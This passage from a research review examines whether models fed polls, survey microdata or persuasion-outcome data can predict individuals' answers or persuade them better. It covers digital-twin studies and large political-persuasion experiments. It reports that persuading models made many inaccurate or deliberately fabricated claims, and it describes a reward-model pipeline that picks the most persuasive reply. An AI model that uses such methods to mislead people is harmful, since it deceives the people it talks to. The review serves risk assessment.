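The base models' estimates were mostly at least as good as assuming equal shares for every answer, so some of this knowledge comes from pretraining. Pretraining text includes both published polls and ordinary argument, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Doing so would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they had seen the polls.

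### Comparisons with real polls

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew tested synthetic surveys using digital twins against its own polling in 2026. The results were poor, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

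Both errors could come from giving every synthetic respondent the most likely answer for their group. Suppose 60% of younger people and 40% of older people are worried about a new technology. A model that answers this way by age will show all of the younger respondents as worried and none of the older ones. It gets each group's majority view right but exaggerates the difference between the groups from 20 points to 100.

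*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, from the company Verasight, compares synthetic answers from a model with human answers, question by question. Where people could choose several options, the model systematically left out some that real respondents had selected. Morris and Leff (2026) concluded in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that synthetic samples failed to reproduce human answers on both political and non-political questions.

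Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with synthetic ones. Pew Research Center doesn't sell surveys in the same way, but it is also committed to interviewing people, which it calls a core philosophical point of polling. Grief-Albert and colleagues have no such stake and think base models could be useful substitutes, but they found the same exaggeration in post-trained models.

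### Remembering published polls

Pretraining text includes many poll results, so a model can sometimes answer a survey question from memory. The errors in Verasight's tests fit this explanation. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people wanted in Congress. Pollsters ask both questions constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, THESEUS was wrong by as much as 12.8 points. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris also found larger errors on questions that went beyond a model's training data.

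Memory is only one possible explanation. Approval of Trump depends heavily on party, so a model given a person's party could predict their answer without having been trained on any polls. Opinions on obscure questions are harder to infer from a person's party or age. Memory and inference probably both contribute, but these comparisons don't show how much each one does.

A model that had only memorized poll results would be of little use to a manipulator, because anyone can look up a published poll. Training on survey answers would help a manipulator more if it let the model predict answers that nobody has published.

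Newer models have not reliably been better at simulating survey respondents. Verasight first tried five OpenAI models and got its best results from the small GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's later o3 and GPT-5 did worse. Morris and colleagues also found that neither combining several models nor supplying live news helped. Raising the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger sample reduces random error, but not the errors that synthetic respondents share because they all come from the same model.

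Larger models do seem to be better at estimation. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for percentages, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models made smaller errors than the 7-billion ones, and the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 did better still. So the disappointing results for newer models may reflect how they role-play more than what they know.

### What training on answers adds

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Researchers can directly measure what survey answers add by scoring the same model before and after fine-tuning on them.

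Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind, reported in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They built a dataset, SocSci210, of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments that academics had run on representative samples of Americans. Each record lists a participant's demographics (such as age, race, sex and income), what they read or saw, the question that followed, and their answer. For instance, an experiment might show some people an alarming headline about young Americans' savings and then ask everyone how worried they are about the economy.

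The researchers fine-tuned two small open models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. They scored the models by Wasserstein distance, this time as a fraction of the whole answer scale.

| Predictions for 40 unseen experiments | Qwen2.5-14B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.205 | 0.219 |
| Told to reason first, no fine-tuning | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.151 | 0.153 |

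Before fine-tuning, Qwen did no better than answers spread evenly over the scale, which would score 0.203. The best score anyone could expect is about 0.125, because a second sample of real people would also differ a little from the first. Fine-tuning improved Qwen's score by 26%, which took it about two thirds of the way to that best score. On a scale from 1 to 7, its typical error fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9. The fine-tuned Qwen also scored better than GPT-4o, a much stronger general model at the time, which scored 0.174.

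The 26% improvement is less impressive when compared with the middle row, where the models were told to reason before answering. That instruction achieved about 70% of the improvement without any survey data, so the models already had much of what they needed but were not using it. Compared with the instruction alone, fine-tuning reduced Qwen's error by a further 9% and LLaMA's by 12%.

Putting survey answers in the prompt also helped a little. When the prompt included five people's answers to a similar question, GPT-4o's score improved from 0.174 to 0.161 (lower is better). A customer could do this without retraining the model.

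The gains were much larger when the model had been trained on part of the same experiment. For this test, the researchers used LLaMA3-8B and experiments with at least four versions of the material shown to participants. They trained the model on three quarters of the versions and had it predict answers for the rest. The distance between its predictions and people's actual answers fell from 0.219 to 0.063, a 71% improvement. A fresh sample of people would be expected to have a distance of 0.090. For new questions within an experiment it had been trained on, the improvement was 49%.

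Kolluri and colleagues suggest that models can predict how a change in the material shifts people's answers but get the starting point wrong. Suppose 70% of people support a policy before reading anything, and an article adds 3 points. A model that starts at 40% will do badly on every version of the article, even if it predicts the 3-point increase correctly. Training it on answers to some versions corrects the starting point for the others, which removes most of the error.

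Two other results suggest that the models learned more about how people's answers spread over a scale than about particular kinds of people. Improvement levelled off after training on about 10% of the participants. And on unseen experiments, the kind of fine-tuning that best matched groups' answers made predictions for individuals slightly worse. This can happen because a model that reproduces the full spread of answers will, on average, miss individuals by more than one that always guesses near the middle.

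SocSci210 is closer to persuasion-outcome data than a normal poll, since it records what people saw before they answered. A campaign might hope to use a model trained on such data to test messages before paying for a real trial. The distances above are a poor guide to whether that would work, because they are calculated separately for each message. Choosing the best message depends on the differences between messages, which are often only a few points. Earlier studies that Kolluri and colleagues cite found that language models exaggerated such effects by 2 to 10 times, and got the direction of significant effects wrong 10% to 32% of the time.

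### Filling gaps in a small or lopsided survey

Holtdirk and colleagues tested how well a model can generalise from people who differ from those whose votes it predicts. They used interviews with German voters after the 2017 federal election to test how well each method predicted votes from details such as age, education, religion, views on immigration and party identification. They compared small Llama models, with and without fine-tuning, against an untuned GPT-4o and standard statistical classifiers. The classifiers have no information about Germany beyond the survey, so a fine-tuned model that beats them must be drawing on its pretraining.

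When trained on 80% of the interviews, the fine-tuned models and the classifiers performed about equally well, and both clearly beat every model without fine-tuning. GPT-4o predicted too many votes for parties at the extremes and almost never predicted that someone had not voted. When trained on a random 5% to 40% of the interviews, the fine-tuned Llama did better than the classifiers.

The researchers then trained only on students, who made up 6% of the sample. The two larger Llama models came considerably closer to the national result than either the classifiers or GPT-4o. They had evidently combined the students' answers with prior information about how students differ from everybody else. Their advantage was much less clear when the training data came only from residents of Thuringia, an eastern state where the far-right AfD is unusually strong. When it came only from unemployed people,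 who made up 2% of the sample, GPT-4o without fine-tuning did best.

A model trained on a wide range of text needs fewer interviews to predict what groups think, and training it on some interviews can correct the errors that remain. This supports the assumption that opinion data adds something to ordinary writing, at least for small models from 2024. It is less certain how much opinion data would improve a current model, because a larger model may start with smaller errors, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

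### When opinion has moved

Neither of these fine-tuning experiments tested whether a model stays accurate as public opinion changes. The German models were trained and tested within a single election. SocSci210 held out some experiments for testing, but did not train on earlier years and test on later ones.

The Pew figures on young adults and AI show how quickly survey answers can become outdated. A model that had learned the exact 2024 share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited would now be off by 16 points. Grief-Albert and colleagues had the opposite problem, because they scored models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 against answers from 2019. Some of what they counted as error may reflect real changes in opinion since 2019.

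Forecasting an election avoids both problems, since no model can have read the result. In November 2026 Verasight published a test on 14 competitive US Senate races. Its researchers created 1,000 synthetic voters for each state, matched to the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. They then used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate how likely each voter was to choose each candidate, and fixed the forecasts five weeks before election day.

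| | Synthetic voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The polls were slightly more accurate than the synthetic voters. The typical error here is a root-mean-square, which gives extra weight to large misses. Subtracting each method's average lean leaves errors of about 6 points for the synthetic voters and 5 for the polls. The difference of one correctly called race out of 14 could easily be luck. Verasight fixed the forecasts in advance, so it could not pick a flattering comparison after the votes came in. But it built the synthetic voters itself, and a company that sells synthetic polls might build better ones.

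Verasight's synthetic voters usually got the direction of differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79 against a large poll of real voters, but made the differences too small. Pew found differences that were too large. This may be because Verasight took probabilities from its model, which avoids turning a 60% chance into a certain vote. The largest errors were for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Their votes are the hardest to infer from party or voting history, and they are often the people a campaign would most like to know about.

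Even with up-to-date figures on party identification, GPT-6 Sol, a current model, was less accurate than polls on a subject people write about constantly. The test included no other models, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Sol improved on older ones.

### Correcting a model with fresh interviews

Someone who wants to know what the public thinks now doesn't have to choose between a model and a poll. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, combined the two with a method called prediction-powered inference:

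estimate = average prediction across a very large file of people + average of (real answer − predicted answer) in a small survey

Suppose a model predicts from census records that 55% of the population supports a policy. A researcher also interviews 1,000 people and finds that their support is 6 points lower than the model predicted for those same people. The corrected estimate is 49%. The estimate can still be accurate when the model is badly biased, because the researcher uses the interviews to measure the bias and subtract it.

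The predictions are useful if they explain some of the variation in people's answers. Statisticians call the share they explain *R*². In the simplest case, using the predictions makes a survey of *n* people as precise as one of *n* ÷ (1 − *R*²) people. With an *R*² of 0.10, 1,000 interviews are as precise as about 1,110 would be without the predictions.

Wei and Zhu tried this on 83 opinion and health questions from two large US surveys. Conventional statistical predictors, including some trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys, improved the real survey as much as 7% to 12% more interviews would have. Language models playing respondents also helped, but less. The gains were generally smaller for opinion questions than for health questions.

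These gains are small for a pollster and would be small for a manipulator too. Most of the information about current opinion still came from the new interviews. By the formula above, gains of 7% to 12% correspond to an *R*² of about 0.07 to 0.11, so people's demographic and economic circumstances explained roughly a tenth of the variation in their answers. The unexplained variation averages out in estimates for a large group, but it remains in full when predicting what one particular person will say.

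## Can a model predict what one particular person will say?

A model given many of a person's earlier answers can predict some of their new ones better, but the improvement depends on how closely the old and new questions are related. On a general survey of social attitudes, a current model given a long interview with someone matches about 69% of their answers, compared with 60% when it has only details such as age, race and politics. In a large test on unfamiliar topics, hundreds of earlier answers barely improved accuracy.

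### Building a digital twin

Researchers can usually build a digital twin by prompting a model, without retraining it. They put one real person's earlier answers in the prompt, tell the model to imitate that person, and ask it a question whose answer is not in the prompt.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built AI twins of 1,052 US adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which asked fixed questions about their life and views and improvised follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, along with a personality test and some games played for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

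Researchers can also build twins from survey answers alone. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had 2,058 Americans answer 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning skills and attitudes to money. The researchers held back 88 questions for testing, mostly experiments on judgement and decisions about whether to buy a product, and put the answers to the rest in the prompt. Participants later answered the 88 questions again. The dataset is public, whereas Park and colleagues have not released their interviews.

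### Accuracy relative to a person's own consistency

People don't always give the same answer twice. In Park and colleagues' study, participants repeated their own answer to 79.5% of the survey questions after two weeks. No twin could be expected to do much better than that, so researchers often report a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = share of the person's answers that the twin matches ÷ share that the person matches when asked again

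The best-known result in this field is a normalised figure. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports that the first version of the interview-based twins replicated people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did. This does not mean that 85% of the predictions were right. Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with these results:

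| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

A method that ignores the individual already gets a normalised accuracy of 75%, so 87% is less impressive than it sounds. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the demographics-only score and the person's own consistency a twin closes. The interview closes 47% of that gap, and the interview and survey together close 65%, which are substantial gains. In the first version, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the interview added about 15 points of normalised accuracy over demographics. The table shows a gain of 11 points.

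The Twin-2K-500 twins predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy. When people answered the same questions again, they matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 88%. The measure gives partial credit for near misses, so even random answers score 59.2%. Toubia and colleagues did not test twins built from demographics alone, so their 88% doesn't show how much the hundreds of other answers contributed.

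### New questions for the same people

Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026), a group led by Columbia University, ran the missing comparison in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or attitudes to hiring algorithms. Many of the materials were unpublished, so the model could not have learned those results in training. Four of the researchers had helped build Twin-2K-500 and had no obvious reason to want the twins to fail.

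The researchers scored each answer by its distance from the real one:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| ÷ range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' for each outcome. A high correlation means that people who gave high answers mostly had twins that gave high answers too.

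| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference of 0.002 between full twins and demographics-only twins could easily be due to chance. The full twins did have a higher correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak. It means the predictions could account for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation between people. The researchers had registered the outcomes and the use of correlation in advance, but added the accuracy measure and the comparison with demographics later.

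The twins' answers also varied too little from person to person on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin's answers were closest to those of the demographics-only twin, next closest to those of a model told nothing about the person, and furthest from the person's own. Pew's tests of synthetic surveys found a similar reliance on group membership.

A higher correlation can be useful even with hardly any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographics-only twins might predict 3 for both. Full twins might predict 3 and 5, which are still off by one point each but put the two people in the right order. The order is enough for an advertiser choosing whom to contact first, but not for someone trying to anticipate a particular person's answer.

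### Correlation across questions and across people

Park and colleagues originally reported correlations much higher than 0.2, but Peng and colleagues point out that the two groups measured different things. The interview study calculated a correlation across questions for each person, while the Columbia-led study calculated one across people for each question.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and a model predicts the average answer for both of them.

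| Statement | Ana | Ben | Prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents should read to their children | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| AI will take many people's jobs | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| I would let a chatbot choose my doctor | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Across the three questions, the predictions correlate at 0.98 with Ana's answers and 0.87 with Ben's. Every prediction is off by one point, so the accuracy is 0.833 for both people. But on each question the model makes the same prediction for both, even though Ana is clearly more wary of AI than Ben. Peng and colleagues would therefore count the correlation across people as zero.

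A high correlation across questions mostly shows that a model can predict which statements are popular. This is useful for predicting what groups think, but it relies on information about people in general. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same pattern when they tested six other models on the Twin-2K-500 questions. Correlations across questions were medium to large, while most correlations across people were below 0.3. On about half of the tasks, correlations across people were no better than random answers might produce.

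### When earlier answers help

The choice of correlation explains only part of the disagreement. Park and colleagues found a 9-point gain in matched answers when they based their twins on an interview instead of demographics. Giving everyone the average answer would not produce that gain, so those twins must have captured something about individuals.

The most likely explanation is that their old and new questions were more closely related. Both the interviews and the General Social Survey covered work, family and views on society. Park and colleagues removed the survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but an interview still contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The Columbia-led studies asked about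 subjects that a personality test or a reasoning puzzle gives little information about.

Results within each study support this explanation. Park and colleagues' twins did no better than demographics-only ones at predicting how people would divide or risk real money in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.29 with an interview and survey answers, 0.27 with demographics, and 0.28 when guessing the average choice for everyone. Zhang and Ma found that a selection of closely related earlier answers predicted people's answers to a personality test nearly as well as all their earlier answers did.

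In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026), a small OpenAI model predicted whether people would buy certain products at a given price. It was right about 57% of the time with the full survey transcript and about 62% of the time with evidence from only seven questions (four on restraint in spending and three on liking unusual brands), plus rules for when to use that evidence. People repeated their own earlier choices 85% of the time. The test covered only 30 people and 20 products, but it suggests that long transcripts contain useful information that models fail to pick out.

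### What microdata about one person adds

Most organisations don't have transcripts of two-hour interviews, but many have years of survey answers from the same people. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) tested whether such records are enough to predict a person's answers. They used individual responses from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed German households since 1984 and was not designed for building digital twins. For each of 500 people, they gave three open models up to 728 answers and 38 demographic details, then asked the models to predict the person's answers to 183 other questions.

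Giving a model a person's full set of answers instead of demographics raised accuracy by an average of 5.2 percentage points and the correlation across people by 0.22. The best correlation was 0.59, about three times the Columbia-led result. In a separate analysis of one model, accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the third of questions that were hardest to answer without knowing the person, and by 2.2 points on the easiest third. Many questions get the same answer from nearly everyone, and a model can predict those answers without microdata.

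The first quarter of the extra answers did not improve accuracy, and most of the gain came from the next two quarters. Choosing the questions on which people differed most worked no better than choosing at random. The German test covered ten areas of life, so a larger set of answers was more likely to include something relevant to each new question. The shopping test needed evidence for only one kind of decision, which may explain why seven questions could beat a whole transcript there.

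The correlation of 0.59 is limited evidence that a model can predict opinions, because only about 7 of the 183 test questions were about attitudes, values or personality. Most were about matters such as migration history, housing, jobs and income, where one fact often implies another. Such a file could reveal a lot about a household's circumstances, but how well it would predict that household's view on a new political question is much less certain. In an earlier preprint of the Columbia-led study, also titled *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report lower correlations for political questions and for questions where one answer looks more respectable, and higher correlations for questions on personality and on people's dealings with technology.

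### Predicting mistakes

To exploit weaknesses in someone's judgement, a manipulator needs to predict where it goes wrong, and digital twins are poor at this. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of people refused, but only 4% of their digital twins did. The researchers also asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, after mentioning a high or low number to sway the guess, and 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer of 54.

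Models reproduce some human biases, partly because their training data describes those biases. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with an option already selected for them. The twins showed it strongly in a classic published experiment but not at all in a newly designed one. At least for the models of 2025, this is evidence against the fear that a model trained on behavioural research could exploit the same weakness in any new situation.

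Twins also overestimate how strongly people react to what they read. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on the participants and their twins. Twins built only from demographics exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced this to 4.9, which is still far too high for judging how much a message would influence someone. The twins mostly got the relative sizes of the five experiments' effects right.

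### Newer models and direct training

Newer models have not solved the problem of unfamiliar questions. In the preprint, Peng and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, a DeepSeek model and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. None did better overall than the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which had a correlation of 0.232. Zhang and Ma's models, which included DeepSeek V4-Flash, had accuracies of 68% to 72% on the Twin-2K-500 test questions, about the same as the original twins. Nobody has yet published results from testing the strongest models of late 2026 on the 19 studies, so those models could do better.

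Direct training helps more when it includes other people's answers to the test questions. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, in this way and tested it on participants whose answers it had not seen. With each person's interview and survey answers in the prompt, the model matched 75.2% of answers, up from 69.0% before training. But a conventional statistical method using demographics and other survey answers matched 72.6%, practically the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with everything in its prompt. Anyone with the microdata could therefore have made fairly good predictions without a language model. A language model's main advantage is that it can attempt questions nobody in the data has answered.

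Developers can also train a small add-on to the model for each person. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) first trains a shared add-on on everyone's answers, then adjusts it slightly to fit one person's 20 to 40 answers. The adjustment takes one or two minutes on a single high-end chip, and the paper reports better predictions than earlier methods of training per-person add-ons. The cost of training is therefore unlikely to stop a company that already has the answers.

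Information about a person helps a model predict their answers more than training on strangers' answers does. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B with only demographics to describe each person, it matched 62.2% of answers, 3 percentage points more than predicting the most common answer for everyone. Without this training, the same model matched 69.0% when it had the person's own interview and survey answers. Microdata about other people can teach a model which answers tend to go together, but the model can only apply those patterns to a person it has information about.

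A model may not need much information about a person to predict their answers. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, leaving the equivalent of about 24 minutes, Claude Opus 5.5 still matched 67.1% of answers. It matched 68.7% when given a bullet-point summary that removed the person's own wording. A company that keeps notes on its users' long conversations with a chatbot might hold comparable information, although these studies did not test chat histories.

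Public posts have been less useful. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The models' answers were not consistently better with the posts than without them, and adding more posts did not reliably help. Predictions were worst for people with unusually high or low scores. The study used older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones might do better. A model that can identify who wrote an unsigned post may still be unable to predict how that person would answer a questionnaire.

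## Does knowing someone's opinions make an AI better at persuading them?

Knowing someone's opinions makes an AI system only slightly better at changing their mind about a political issue. In the largest experiment so far, personal information added less than half a percentage point to the effect of a conversation, while instructing the AI to supply facts and evidence added more than two. Records of earlier conversations and their effects on people also helped some models more than personal information did. In ordinary use, however, people seldom argue about politics with chatbots.

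### When a tailored message can do better

Personalisation means changing a message to fit what the sender knows about the reader. It can help only if different people respond best to different messages, and holding different opinions isn't enough for that. In general:

gain from tailoring = average effect when everyone gets the message that works best on them − average effect of the best single message

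Suppose a campaign has one message about jobs and one about prices, and its audience is half younger people and half older people. The table shows how many points of support each message would add in two invented cases.

| | Jobs message | Prices message |
|---|---|---|
| Younger people, both cases | 6 | 4 |
| Older people, case A | 5 | 3 |
| Older people, case B | 3 | 5 |

In case A, the jobs message works better on everybody, so tailoring the message to age gains nothing, even if most younger people support the policy and most older people oppose it. In case B, either message alone adds an average of 4.5 points, and sending each age group the one that works better on it adds 5.5, a gain of 1 point. If the campaign guesses people's age group correctly only 70% of the time, the average drops to 4.9 and the gain to 0.4.

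An opinion survey can show that younger people support the policy and older people don't, but the numbers in the table have to come from showing people the messages and measuring how they respond.

### Early studies of personalised messages

Long before chatbots, political campaigns used microtargeting, which means fitting advertisements to small groups of voters. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) found that how much this adds to persuasion depended on the issue. According to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), randomly chosen messages and optimised ones both moved opinion on universal basic income, but only microtargeted messages clearly moved opinion on an immigration policy.

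Language models made it easy to write a separate message for each reader, and some early studies found that this tailoring made messages more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT match messages to readers' psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages had more influence than generic ones. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found small but consistent gains from matching political advertisements to readers' personalities. They estimated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade about 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. An overlapping team, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, found in *Warning people that they are being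 microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of matched advertisements.

That estimate of 2,490 people came from ratings of how persuasive the advertisements seemed, which is weaker evidence than a change of opinion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to hidden physiological signals, treats the two as separate outcomes. It cites experiments where a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change their donations.

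Hackenburg and Margetts made a stricter comparison in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). They tested political messages that GPT-4 wrote using the reader's political and demographic details against the best message written without those details. Both kinds persuaded people, but the tailored messages were no more persuasive on average.

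The strongest support for the worry came from live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had participants debate either GPT-4 or another person, and gave some of these opponents personal information about the participant. The odds that a participant moved towards their opponent's view were 81% higher with GPT-4 that had this information than with a human who didn't. When GPT-4 also lacked the information, the odds were 22% higher than with the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

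Those figures don't settle whether the personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive, because the experiment was too small. The odds were 49% higher with the information than without it, but the margin of uncertainty runs from 3% lower to 128% higher. The original paper reported a significant difference between the two versions, which the *Author Correction* (Salvi et al., 2026) traced to a calculation error.

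Wrong guesses about a reader can also make a message less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse than generic appeals. Several models relied on stereotypes when guessing the age of a 17-year-old who wrote formally, and a system that does this would sometimes send mismatched messages.

### Personal information compared with other methods

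Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments large enough to detect small gains. They recruited 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025, and used 19 models to argue about 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Those in the treatment groups then spent an average of nine minutes discussing the issue with a model instructed to persuade them, and everyone rated the statements again. The effect of a conversation is the difference between the treatment groups' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

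The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. In the simplest, they put the participant's rating and written explanation in the model's prompt. They also fine-tuned models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI. Finally, they gave the same details to a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies so the system can send the most promising one.

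These methods added a pooled 0.43 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 point in any study. Other changes had much larger effects.

| Change to the system | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal information, all three methods | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 |
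| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning open models on the most persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | 1.59 |
| Newer post-training by OpenAI for GPT-4o | 3.50 |

In this experiment, the model was given the participant's opinion on the issue under discussion and the reasons for it, which is about as relevant as opinion data can be. National survey data would show only what people of the participant's age or party tend to think, which is unlikely to help more.

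One possible explanation is that a chatbot learns much of this during the conversation. A participant who worries about the cost of a policy can say so in their first message, and a model without a profile can respond to that. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of having someone's views in advance over learning them during the conversation. A leaflet can't respond to its reader, so advance knowledge could help more with leaflets, although Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage for single messages either.

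The researchers also compared eight strategies for arguing, and the ones that most depend on understanding the other person did badly. In moral reframing, the model ties its case to the listener's core values. In deep canvassing, it draws out the listener's views before arguing. Both were less persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling the model to supply information worked best, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

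Across all conversations, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer post-training that made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive also lowered its share of accurate claims by about 13 points.

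False claims seem to have been a by-product of making many claims, not what changed people's minds. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The most persuasive combinations of model and method had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. The models made about 22 checkable claims in each of those conversations, and 30% were inaccurate.

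### Learning from what changed people's minds

The reward model learned from persuasion-outcome data. To build it, the researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which they had measured participants' beliefs, and fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict the persuasive outcome from the conversation up to a given point. They then used it as follows:

1. The participant sends a message.
2. The persuading model writes at least 12 possible replies.
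3. The reward model predicts how persuasive the conversation would be if it continued with each reply.
4. The system sends the reply with the highest prediction and discards the others.

Suppose a participant objects that a carbon tax would hurt poor households. The AI could describe a rebate for low earners or appeal to the interests of future generations. If people who raised this objection in earlier conversations shifted more toward supporting the tax after hearing about rebates, the reward model can learn to score the rebate reply higher.

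This method raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their possible replies were more alike, so the reward model had less to choose from.

A survey couldn't have trained the same reward model, because survey answers contain no examples of an objection being overcome. A model trained on them can learn that a 45-year-old in Leeds is likely to oppose a carbon tax. A system could try to generate the missing examples by training against simulated audiences, but this would work only if the simulated people reacted as real people do.

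Even when trained on persuasion outcomes, the reward model mostly learned what persuades people in general, and giving it participants' personal details helped little. Using it led open models to make about one more factual claim per conversation, while the share of their claims that were accurate fell by about 2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations brought no clear gain, possibly because some of those participants would have changed their minds whatever the model said. The reward model also learned from conversations that failed to persuade, so it had a better basis for distinguishing strong arguments from participants who were easy to persuade.

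Collecting such data is fairly cheap. At the rates assumed in *Risks from AI persuasion*, participants' time for 56,283 conversations would cost about $190,000. Some data is already public. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) released 3,080 conversations between language models and 770 Italian adults, who each discussed one topic in four weekly sessions. The records include personality scores, demographic details and participants' own reports of how much each conversation had changed their opinion.

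Talk2AI is about a twentieth of the size of the reward model's training set and less suitable for training such a model. Participants estimated how far their opinion had moved, instead of rating the same statement before and after. The models were also told to point out fallacies, not to win people over to an assigned position. In another study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) published only 24 example transcripts from nearly 19,000 conversations. They withheld the rest partly because transcripts labelled with their outcomes could be used to train persuasion models.

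### Persuading strangers better than experts do

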